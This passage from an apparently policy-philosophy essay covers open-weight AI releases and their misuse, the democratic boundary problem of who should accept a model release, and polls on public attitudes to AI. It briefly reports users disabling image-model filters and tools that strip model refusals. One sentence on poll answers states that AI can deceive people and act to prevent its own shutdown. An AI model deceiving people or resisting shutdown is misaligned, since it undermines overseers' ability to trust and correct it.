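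This is a serious problem for a rule that applies only to release. If the public refuses a model, the company can still use it internally, so the vote denies the model to everyone except the people Howard and Weidmann worry about most. An acceptance requirement would avoid this only if it also covered development or internal use, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* does. Howard opposes rules on development too. He expects that enforcing them would eventually mean monitoring what people do with their own computers, and he fears that a licensing board would be undemocratic and perhaps the most powerful body in the world. Holding a vote might address his concern about democracy, but it would not address his concern about surveillance.

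The weakest step in the argument is the claim that publishing weights shares power. A hobbyist with a laptop and a company with a data centre can download the same model, but the company can run thousands of copies and improve it faster. Kapoor and colleagues think open models can increase competition in some parts of the industry but probably won't reduce concentration in computing and specialised chips. Publishing weights also depends on someone being willing to pay for training. Z.ai gave its next model, GLM-5.3, only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

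Howard would regulate the use of models instead of their development. People who caused harm would be liable for it, companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and society would protect obvious targets such as machines that print DNA. He also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That distinction was reasonable in 2023 but is hard to maintain now. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside the laboratory, where he wanted to leave developers alone.

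### Stable Diffusion and GPT-4chan

Two releases from 2022 show what the argument looked like in practice.

Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 22 August 2022, shortly after they had leaked. Stable Diffusion could run on a good home computer, while OpenAI's rival system, DALL-E 2, ran only on OpenAI's servers and refused sexual and violent requests. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images and a licence that banned various harmful uses, but people with their own copies could disable the filter and ignore the licence. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, argued that users were responsible for behaving ethically and legally, and that harmful images would be a very small share of the total.

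Artists and programmers quickly built new tools around the model. People also used it to make pornography of real women. In September Anna Eshoo, a congresswoman from California, urged White House officials to act against such releases. Stability AI removed much of the sexual material from the training data for version 2, released in November. Users complained, and about two weeks later the company issued version 2.1 with looser filtering. People could also keep using the original version.

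Mostaque may have been right that the share was small, but a small share of billions of images could still be a very large number, and the women in them had no part in the decision.

GPT-4chan was a much smaller project. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, further trained GPT-J, an open base model, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He then used bots running the model to post on the board about 15,000 times in one day, without telling readers that the posts came from bots. He also put the model on Hugging Face, where people downloaded it more than 1,000 times before the site blocked access.

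Over 300 researchers signed a letter, organised by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford, condemning Kilcher's deployment as irresponsible. They accepted that there can be good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher, objected that no research ethics board would have approved an experiment on people who didn't know they were in one. Kilcher replied that it was a prank, that readers of that message board expected bots and vile language anyway, and that his critics hadn't pointed to any actual harm.

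Kilcher was probably right that the bots did little damage on a board like that, but this doesn't answer Oakden-Rayner, because an experiment can wrong people without injuring them. People can also condemn Kilcher and still defend open models. Liang, for example, later worked on both the safe-harbour proposal and Kapoor and colleagues' study of open models. The letter's main objection was to how Kilcher used his model, which a rule about releasing weights would not have covered.

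### How much harm do open models add?

People who defend a risky release often say that the same information is already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues turned this defence into a six-step test of marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and older software. The table shows the test's results in early 2024 for two kinds of misuse.

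| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, find flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target celebrities or people they know |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers have long used automated tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images |
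| 3. Existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, and companies pay people who report flaws | Websites can take down known images |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known successful use of open models by attackers | Vast numbers of images; models tailored to one victim, which non-experts can use |
| 5. Ease of defence | AI also helps defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Hard, because models run on phones and laptops and images spread through private channels |
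| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep getting better tools and use them | Released models will stay in use |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws but considerable risk of fake intimate images. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left out parts of the analysis needed to show that open models increased the danger, though those studies might still have been right about the danger itself.

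The test is useful because critics must name a baseline. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it also doesn't account for dangers nobody has thought of. The baseline can also shift. Once one unfiltered model is available, a slightly better one adds little risk by comparison, which was also a problem with OpenAI's step-by-step release of GPT-2.

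More recent evidence casts doubt on the result for hacking. In June 2026 security analysts told Axios that attackers could run GLM-5.2 privately, adapt it to particular targets and use it to write scam emails without any provider seeing their activity (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That month GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

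In late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin. Then, on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software, originally designed for authorised testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said they exploited no new kinds of weakness and the typical attacker had gained no new capability.

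Both sides can cite parts of that report. Even with "no new capability," a criminal who can afford to attack 10,000 companies instead of 100 will find many more with weak security. But the agency also blamed illegal resellers of hosted models, so closed models with safeguards are part of the problem too. It didn't separate open models that still have their refusals from altered ones. The report is good evidence that cheap open models help attackers, but weak evidence about how much removing refusals adds.

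Evidence about other misuse is thinner. NPR describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended a tool for removing refusals to a would-be phone scammer. These are anecdotes. Nobody can monitor models on private computers, so the misuse and the benefits are equally hard to count. Two studies in 2024 found that language models gave people planning a biological attack no significant advantage over the internet in finding information, but the studies tested models far weaker than today's.

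Dave Chismon, a senior official at the British agency, warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. That undermines the assumption in the last row of the table, at least for hacking. Supporters of unfiltered models see this as a reason to lift restrictions, and opponents see it as a reason not to publish the next model. Both could be right, because GLM-5.2 is already in circulation, and blocking a hospital's security team from using an equally capable model protects nobody. A stronger, unpublished model is still out of most attackers' reach, and approved defenders could use it first.

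### Using a tool without asking

That arrangement would give the researchers most of what they want. They can say what they're working on, and many belong to an institution that will vouch for them. A public that rejected the general release of a model could still allow vetted access for security teams, safety researchers and academics. Having universities approve applicants, as Longpre and colleagues suggest, would reduce the risk of favouritism, and a programme for AI research could address Lambert's complaint. Some interpretability researchers would still need the weights, but could perhaps work on them in a secure laboratory.

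They would still depend on someone who could end their access, as Mythos users found in June. SecureWorld's *Alert* contrasts this dependence with GLM-5.2, which people can download and run themselves. Longer notice periods and a right of appeal would help, though probably not in an emergency.

The hobbyists' claim is different because they object to vetting itself. Suppose Anthropic added a tier for novelists that required a photo ID, a description of the book and a two-day wait. A writer working on a violent thriller might accept that. Hartford presumably wouldn't, however simple the application, since he thinks adults shouldn't have to explain to a company why they want to read or write something.

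The strength of the user's claim depends on who bears the risk. He bears most of it himself when he wants erotic stories between invented adults, a political essay or answers to private questions about his own health, so a public veto would be hard to justify. His wish not to explain himself counts for much less when the risk falls on other people, as with fake nudes of a neighbour or an attack on a water company. The difficulty is that the same model weights can be used for all of these things.

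Developers may be able to separate some harmful uses from legitimate ones. NPR reports early research in which removing material about biological weapons from the training data made a model less likely to give harmful information. Such a model could refuse no requests and still be of little use to someone planning an epidemic, while a novelist would hardly notice the difference. The same approach would be much harder for hacking, because a model that can write and repair software has learned most of what an attacker needs.

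## Who counts as society?

Suppose a company wants to put a new model on general release and has promised to ask society first. The model runs on the company's servers, writes software and translates well, but criminals could use it to break into old computer systems. Before the company can hold a vote, somebody has to decide who can take part, which could be anyone from the company's customers to everybody alive.

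Putting the list of who counts to a vote would require first deciding who could vote on it. Citizens of the company's home country might well keep the decision for themselves, while a worldwide electorate would presumably include everyone. Both results would be proper majority decisions, but neither would show that the right people had voted. A further vote on who should settle the list would raise the same question again, without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, quotes Whelan's conclusion that it "cannot be decided democratically".

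In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) asks who should vote on a settlement for Northern Ireland, where people have fought over this question. A unionist would accept a referendum there or across the United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist would reject both electorates because they depend on a border they consider illegitimate. Both could be dedicated democrats, and counting votes more carefully wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

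Arrhenius thinks Whelan's conclusion is too strong. People who favour voting usually have a deeper reason, such as welfare or a fair distribution of influence, and that reason may also indicate who should vote. So the regress shows that a vote can't justify its own boundaries, but an argument from principle might justify them. Political theorists have proposed several such principles, and they give very different answers for the company's model.

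### Everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) uses the principle to argue for public participation in AI, which already influences who gets a loan or a university place. Arrhenius illustrates the principle's appeal with a school board in Waco, Texas. Icelanders should have no say in what the schools teach, but they should have a say in whether the teachers use hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer.

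Robert Goodin (2007) found a flaw in the obvious version of the principle. Who is affected by a vote depends on its result. If the voters refuse the company's model, no translator loses work to it, so perhaps no translator should have voted. If they accept it, translators should have had a vote. The company would need to know the result before it could decide whom to ask.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome, compared with the status quo. That covers the translators however the vote goes. But someone also chooses the options on the ballot, and that choice changes who might be affected. Instead of voting yes or no, people could have chosen between releasing the model, offering it free to poor countries, and scrapping it to spend the money on vaccines. One of those options might affect a nurse in Malawi even if she would never notice the model.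 Since almost anything could go on a ballot, Goodin concludes from this principle that nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

Including nearly everyone is less absurd for a frontier model than for a school curriculum, because an engineered virus or a worldwide attack on software could reach anyone. But a principle that includes nearly everyone in every case can't help to draw a boundary. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and concludes that the principle therefore can't serve its intended purpose.

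David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, doubts that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to vote on it. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), he points out that a job applicant has a lot at stake in the appointment, yet nobody wants applicants on the selection committee. The same goes for employees of firms bidding for a government contract. In the AI case, staff at a rival company could lose their jobs if the model succeeds, but it would be odd to let them vote on whether its developer may sell it. Miller thinks people whose interests are at stake can usually demand due consideration from whoever decides, and sometimes a formal consultation, but only rarely a vote.

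Arrhenius would keep the principle as an ideal for comparing real procedures. On that view, nobody has to identify every affected person. A vote that includes the countries most exposed to attack is better than one that leaves them out, even if both fall far short of the ideal.

### Everyone under coercion

Arash Abizadeh starts from a narrower idea, the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone bound by a decision's rules or coercion. He applies it to borders:

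1. A state may coerce people only if it justifies the coercion to them through a political process in which they can take part.
2. A state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as its own citizens.
3. So the state owes foreigners a say in how it controls its border.

Coercion matters here because it undermines autonomy. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Abizadeh holds that an autonomous life requires the mental capacity to form plans, enough worthwhile options, and independence from other people's wills. Coercion always violates that independence, even when it leaves plenty of options. Abizadeh therefore thinks that the democratic public has no natural boundary and that borders must be justified to people on both sides.

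Applied to the company's model, the principle seems to give foreigners a better claim to a say over a ban than over a release, which is the wrong way round if the main worry is that the model is dangerous. A release doesn't threaten anyone with force. If a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital, he harms the patients, but neither he nor the company has made laws for them. A ban, however, is coercive because the state must threaten people who break it. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, its order restricted people abroad who had no vote in American elections.

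A defender could reply that the state also uses coercion when it stops people from breaking into the company's data centre to switch the model off. Abizadeh does treat property law as coercive. The hospital's patients would then have a say again, at least where the state would use force against them, but by the same reasoning people would have a say over every product that somebody might want to destroy.

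Miller objects to the original argument about borders in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010). He distinguishes coercion from prevention, which rules out a particular course of action and need not undermine autonomy. Suppose Jane tells Peter that she won't join him for dinner if he picks a certain Thai restaurant. She has made one option less attractive, but he still runs his own life. Miller concludes that border controls may restrict foreigners' freedom without entitling them to a democratic say. By the same reasoning, a foreigner barred from one chatbot, with several others to choose from, would have no claim to vote on the ban.

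Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, changes the example so that Jane credibly threatens to kill or imprison Peter if he goes to the restaurant. This is coercion even if Peter has many other restaurants to choose from, and it is much closer to what states do. Abizadeh adds that if laws against particular acts weren't coercive, much of the criminal law would need no democratic justification. His reply seems right about threats of force.

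But Miller limits the principle in another way, by requiring that subjection to a law actually shape a person's life. He is answering Goodin's point that states now claim the power to punish certain crimes, such as terrorism and drug trafficking, wherever people commit them. If being within reach of a law is enough to earn a vote, the all-subjected principle also expands to cover much of the world. Miller adds that few people outside America even know which American laws could apply to them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating people subject to a law as a subset of the people it affects. That would include the hospital's patients again, but it would also bring back the difficulties of the all-affected principle.

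### The states that already exist

The home country's electoral roll is the easiest list to use, but Miller offers a better reason for choosing it. He thinks boundaries should enclose people who are likely to treat each other as political equals and feel some solidarity. Members of a stable electorate vote on many things over many years, so those who lose one vote can expect to win others. Solidarity encourages the losers to obey and the winners not to push their advantage too far. People from all over the world voting on a single model would have little reason to do either.

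The weakness of such an electorate is that it can harm outsiders. Arrhenius imagines the United States holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear bomb. Fallout from a test over the Nevada desert would kill some Americans, while fallout from a test next to the Mexican border would blow into Mexico. American voters choose the border, and if only existing states count, their decision is fully democratic.

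A developer could create a similar choice. Suppose it can train its model to refuse to attack computers in its home country, but extending that protection to the rest of the world would delay the release by a year. Voters at home might happily approve the model as it stands. Miller would say that they owe foreigners due consideration, but foreigners could not vote out a government that ignored them.

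Miller's framework offers a partial solution. He separates three things that people usually treat as one: who decides, the area where the decision applies, and which issues the group may decide. When these don't match, a society can change any of them. For example, the company could offer its hosted model only in countries that had accepted it, instead of the home country giving foreigners a vote on its decision. Each country would then decide about its own users and, to some extent, its own job market. This wouldn't work for downloadable weights, and even with a hosted model it wouldn't protect a hospital in a country that refused, because criminals in a country that accepted could use the model to attack it.

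It also matters which issues a group may decide, the third item in Miller's framework. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues for collective input into a system's infrastructure, training data, objectives and design. These choices may call for different publics. People living near a data centre have a good claim to vote on its noise and water use, but that gives them no special claim to decide which languages the model should support.

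### A say in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects her interests. Strong feelings alone don't count, unlike in quadratic voting. When stakes are roughly equal, as they presumably are in a national election, everyone gets an equal vote. People with no stake get no vote, so the principle determines both who votes and how much each vote counts.

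Suppose releasing the model would lower a translator's welfare by 10 units and raise the welfare of two of her customers by 3 units each. If each person has one vote, the customers win two to one. If each vote is weighted by how much the voter would gain or lose, the translator wins 10 to 6. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes in their own interests, this kind of weighted vote always picks the option with the higher total welfare.

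They also allow extra priority for people who are badly off. If *I* is a person's welfare, her weight in a choice between options *x* and *y* is |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|, where *f* is a function that rises more slowly as *I* gets bigger. If *f* is the square root, a poor farmer whose welfare falls from 25 to 16 has a weight of 5 − 4 = 1. A rich user whose welfare rises from 100 to 121 has the same weight, so the farmer's loss of 9 counts as much as the user's gain of 21.

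Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still useful when officials can measure how much a decision matters to people, because we often know this roughly without knowing which option people prefer. That may be true of translators, some of whom would welcome a tool that did the dull part of their work.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle is less helpful for the model's worst dangers. If the model can help somebody make a deadly virus, a farmer in a country with few hospitals may have his life at stake. If it can't, his stake is close to zero. Officials would have to decide which is true before they could set the weight of his vote, and their answer would largely decide the outcome. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle as a guideline and don't claim that it is always easy to apply. Setting the weights also requires a theory of justice to determine which interests matter, and people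 disagree about that too.

People who know more about AI would not get extra votes. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people additional votes, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that expertise does not give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. An AI researcher could still influence the result by persuading other voters.

In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss an alternative from Goodin and Tanasoca that gives everyone the same total voting power and lets them divide it between decisions as they like. No official would have to measure anybody's stakes. But a hospital worker with a lot at stake in ten decisions would have to spread her votes thinly, while an enthusiast who cared only about this model could use all his votes on it.

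### The candidates

Whichever principle a company or government adopts, it has to apply it to actual groups of people.

Users of the company's earlier models are easy to reach and know something about its products. But the company recruited them, and it could recruit more by giving the product away before the vote. Users also need a vote less than most people because they can leave, an option bystanders don't have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that customers' freedom to go elsewhere can be a legitimate kind of power in a well-functioning market.

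The citizens of the developer's country have a government that can enforce their decision. They may also gain more than other people from the developer's taxes and jobs, which could give them a reason to accept risks to people elsewhere. But their special position depends on where the developer is based. If it moved its headquarters to another country, that country's citizens would count as society instead, although the model and its dangers would be the same.

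The world's adults are a much better match for a danger that could reach anyone. But Abizadeh admits that no global institution exists in which they could take part on the required terms. Each of several billion voters would also have almost no influence, and people in a small country could be outvoted every time. Brighouse and Fleurbaey still think that decisions with worldwide effects call for some kind of world government. In the meantime, countries could negotiate agreements on behalf of their people, which Miller thinks can be legitimate without direct democratic control.

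Workers whom the model might displace have a lot to lose, but they are hard to identify beforehand. A forecast may include translators but miss the people who proofread for them. Giving extra weight only to displaced workers' votes would also be unfair to people with a lot to gain, such as a small exporter who can't afford a translator. If the government promised translators a generous pension, they would have less at stake in the decision, and their share of the vote would shrink under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule.

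People who depend on computer systems that a release would make easier to attack have perhaps the best claim to extra weight, since they may get nothing in return for the danger. Many of them don't know they are exposed. A public register of the hospitals and water companies with the weakest security would inform them, but it would also be very useful to an attacker. Those institutions could vote on their behalf in private, but a water company that wants to avoid paying for new equipment may not share its customers' interests.

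Children will live longest with the results of these decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think age is an imperfect but publicly defensible test of competence, and they would give trustees the votes that children can't yet use. Parents are the obvious trustees for everyday matters. But they don't think parents have any special insight into their children's long-term interests on large political questions, and there they would divide the children's votes equally among the whole electorate. This avoids giving a father of five more power than a childless woman. It also means that counting children changes the result only if adults consider them when they vote.

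Future people can't vote or tell a trustee what they want. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would leave their interests to the electorate as a whole too, and consider it insulting to assume that people care nothing about later generations. But caring may not be enough when present voters get a cheap and useful model and most of the danger falls on people not yet born. A separate trustee might protect them better, but somebody would have to decide how many votes it should cast. If every future person counted equally, the trustee could easily outvote everyone alive.

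AI systems might have a claim as well, if they have interests of their own. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examines proposals to design AI so that it follows society's combined views. Baum argues that designers must decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). They have to decide this at the start, because an AI can't work out society's view until they tell it whose views count. Baum notes that designers who don't rely on society's views still face similar questions about standing, including whether to count future generations or the AI itself. All three decisions would be difficult for the company's model. Standing is uncertain because it is disputed whether any current system has interests. Measurement is unreliable because the company that wants to release the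 model also trained it to answer questions. Aggregation may be the worst problem, because if each copy of the model had a vote, the company could win by buying computers to run more copies. AI systems may still have interests, but for now a human trustee independent of the company would protect them more safely than giving the systems votes.

### One release, four results

The following figures are invented. The company's home country has 250 million adults, 35 per cent of whom favour releasing the model. Of the 5.5 billion adults elsewhere, 55 per cent favour it. Across both groups, one billion people use the company's current model, and 80 per cent of them want the new one.

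| Who votes | Votes available | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the current model | 1 billion | 80% | Release |
| Adults in the home country | 250 million | 35% | No release |
| All the world's adults, one vote each | 5.75 billion | 54% | Release |
| All the world's adults, with 100 votes each for the 100 million most exposed | 15.65 billion | 33% | No release |

Adding 87.5 million supporters at home to 3,025 million abroad gives a world total of 3,112.5 million out of 5,750 million adults. For the last row, suppose that 100 million of these adults depend on systems that the model would make much easier to attack, and only 20 per cent of them are in favour. Counting each of them 100 times turns their 20 million votes in favour into 2,000 million and their 80 million votes against into 8,000 million. The share in favour falls to 5,092.5 million out of 15,650 million votes.

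The only difference in the example is which public the company asks. People's opinions stay the same, and the counts are accurate. A company that could choose would ask its users, and its opponents would ask people in its home country.

A weight much smaller than 100 would also block the release. If each exposed person had eight votes, the release would still pass with just over 50 per cent, but with nine votes each it would fail. Two officials would therefore reach opposite decisions if one thought a hospital patient's stake was worth eight ordinary people's and the other thought it was worth nine. It is hard to imagine a measurement precise enough to settle their disagreement.

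Trustees could have just as much power. Adding 2.4 billion children to the ordinary world vote leaves support at 54 per cent if their votes are divided equally among the adults. If a single trustee casts all the children's votes against the release, support drops to 38 per cent.

The figures are chosen to make the publics disagree. If large majorities of users, home citizens and exposed people all opposed a model, the company would know that it lacked society's acceptance without solving the boundary problem. Surveys in several countries could show how often the publics agree this way. The problem matters most when the people who would benefit from a release support it and the people who would bear the risk oppose it.

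### Two votes in the Florida Keys

That happened in the Florida Keys on 8 November 2016, over genetically modified mosquitoes. The British company Oxitec wanted to release three million male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people near Key West. The males would mate with wild females of *Aedes aegypti*, the species that spreads Zika and dengue, and nearly all the offspring would die young. A dengue outbreak that began in 2009 had infected at least 88 people in the area.

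The US Food and Drug Administration approved the trial in August 2016. Many residents still objected, so the local mosquito control district put the plan to two separate electorates, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically Modified Mosquitoes*. Neither vote was binding. Roen, in *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*, gives the results:

| Electorate | For the trial | Against |
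|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 (35%) | 419 (65%) |
| Monroe County | 23,218 (58%) | 16,912 (42%) |

Key Haven was so small that combining its votes with the county's would have barely changed the county's result. Each Key Haven vote would have had to count more than 30 times for the neighbourhood's opposition to outweigh the county's support.

Scientific American's *Florida Keys Voters Split on Genetically Modified Mosquito Trial* explains that these mosquitoes fly only a few hundred yards in their lives. The people most exposed to the trial, planned for Key Haven, were therefore easy to identify, and opponents there said they didn't want to be guinea pigs. But if the method worked, the whole county could benefit, and Miami-Dade County, with 2.7 million people and its own Zika outbreak, was watching closely. The petition against the trial brought in another group, one that no one had defined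 in advance. A woman who lived a few miles from Key Haven started it, and it gathered more than 168,000 signatures, over twice the population of the Keys.

The final decision belonged to the mosquito control district's five-member board. Most of its members had promised to follow the public's vote, but that promise didn't settle the decision once two publics had voted differently. Three of the five seats were on the same ballot (WLRN, 2016), and one member lost his after 20 years. *Florida Keys split on using genetically engineered mosquitoes to fight Zika* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reports that the chairman, Phil Goodman, was happy with the results. He thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety, and he expected the board to approve a trial elsewhere in the county. The board then approved the contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters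 Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*.

Moving the trial would let the county run its experiment while respecting Key Haven's refusal, but a board that took acceptance seriously would ask the new neighbourhood again once it had picked the site. Goodman pointed out that only two precincts in the county had voted against the mosquitoes, so the new site would probably be in a place that had voted in favour. People there, though, had voted when the proposed site was somebody else's neighbourhood. Key Haven's voters were the only ones who knew that the mosquitoes were coming to their own streets, and they refused by almost two to one.

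An AI developer has less room for compromise. It can keep a hosted model out of a country that refuses it, but it can't move the risk of cyberattacks to a country that has agreed to bear it.

### Starting with an imperfect public

The public for a general-purpose model is harder to define than the public for Key Haven, a place everyone in the Keys knew. Cohen and Suzor observe that the boundaries of a model's public shift and expand as people find new uses for it. A list of who belongs to that public could be right on the day of release and wrong a year later if a company starts using the model to assess asylum claims.

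One response is to let the people affected come forward instead of listing them beforehand. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and act together. Its example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to patients across the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first but had to include patients and donors' families, and after a decade the group reached a rough compromise that most of them could accept. Few AI companies would wait that long, and Dewey's approach also favours people who can find each other. Kidney patients meet in clinics and have doctors who know what the algorithm does, but people exposed to a future cyberattack may never learn that they have anything in common.

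Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, thinks it is better to begin with an imperfect public than to wait for a perfect one. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now", a statement addressed to economists, policymakers and technology leaders. Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the statement mentions society only once, as a beneficiary, and asks, "Who is 'we'?" She wants a worldwide consultation run through the big chatbots, followed by slower deliberation. She accepts that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the result would have limited legitimacy. But she notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations kept them and corrected the exclusion of women.

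A first list of voters can be good enough to start with, provided that the people it leaves out have a realistic way to get onto it. This is a good answer to Whelan's regress, the problem that a legitimate vote seems to require an earlier legitimate vote on who may take part. If that were a strict requirement, no democracy could ever have begun. The proviso matters because women waited generations for the vote and lived under laws they had no part in making. An AI company that began by asking its users might be slow to add people who were likely to say no.

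Whose acceptance counts also depends on whether the decision can be revisited. A country that missed the first vote on a hosted model could join the next one and help to withdraw the model. Downloadable weights can't be withdrawn once they are published, so a company would need to include a much wider public in the first decision.

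## How could public acceptance be measured?

Once a government has decided whose acceptance a release needs, it can survey those people, let them vote, or pick some of them at random to study the question on everyone's behalf. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times, and AI companies have run several public consultations, but none of these polls or consultations determined whether a company could release a model.

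### The poll behind the Statement

On 19 October 2025, three days before it launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults. The headline result was that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was provably safe and controllable.

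That figure combines two different answers. Bryson Gillette, which ran the poll between 29 September and 5 October, published the full results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Thirty per cent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 per cent would allow it once somebody had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Good enough evidence would meet that second group's safety requirement, and they may not want any further say.

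Respondents also chose who should decide whether and how to develop such systems. Their three most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies. The poll is therefore decent evidence that Americans want someone to check superhuman AI before anyone builds it, but weak evidence that they want to decide for themselves.

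Support for unrestricted development reached 52 per cent among people who work on AI, but only 39 per cent among people who use AI every day. A company could therefore report majority support by asking people in its own industry, but not by asking its most frequent users. The figure for AI workers is rough, because they were presumably a small part of the sample, and hard to interpret, because respondents could support several policies at once. The three policies that AI workers liked most were all forms of regulation, so each must have had at least 52 per cent support, and some workers must have supported both heavy regulation and unrestricted development.

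Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can do. Among high scorers, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI either never or only once it was safe, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. The test may partly measure distrust, because the correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and somebody who distrusts AI is more likely to get those right. So the gap doesn't clearly show that people grow more cautious as they learn more.

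### How much the wording matters

Newer polls have mostly asked about the speed of development. In five national polls from 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of Americans thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). One of these polls came from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans in that poll thought so.

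*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes, including ones by Pew, Quinnipiac University and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. The table gives some questions from both sets, lightly shortened except where quoted.

| Pollster and date (2026) | Question | Answers |
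|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; not fast enough 8% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should AI companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%; slow down 47%; current pace 14%; faster 5% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Should AI companies stop development, slow it down, keep the current pace, or speed up? | Stop 12%; slow down 43%; current pace 37%; speed up 7% |
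| Quinnipiac, September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%; somewhat 35% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | More concerned 52%; equally both 37%; more excited 9% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | Will AI do more harm or more good? | More harm 55%; more good 34% |

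Quinnipiac found 30 per cent in favour of stopping, while CBS News found 12 per cent about a week earlier. The pollsters used different methods, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. Stopping until someone can evaluate a system's safety might mean a delay of a few months, whereas "stop development" sounds permanent.

A bigger sample wouldn't fix this. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin of error is at most about 0.98/√*n*, which is 2.2 percentage points for 2,000 people and half a point for about 38,000. Quinnipiac and CBS News differ by 18 points on stopping. If a release depended on a poll, whoever wrote the question could sometimes determine the result through its wording.

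The choice of answers a poll offers also affects its results. Over a third of Pew's respondents chose the middle option, and only 9 per cent were mainly excited. When Quinnipiac asked about harm and good, 34 per cent gave the positive answer. A campaigner could cite either 9 or 34 per cent as the share of Americans who favour AI.

Polls are more useful for tracking change, if the question stays roughly the same. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. Roser notes that Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, explaining the technology first and asking about "computer programs". That difference seems too small to explain a 15-point rise.

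How pollsters recruit people can distort the results more than the question they ask. Roser leaves out polls of online panels that anyone can join. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, and the figure was 3 per cent. Bryson Gillette describes its respondents as randomly selected, but its account of the method leaves out how people joined the panel it used.

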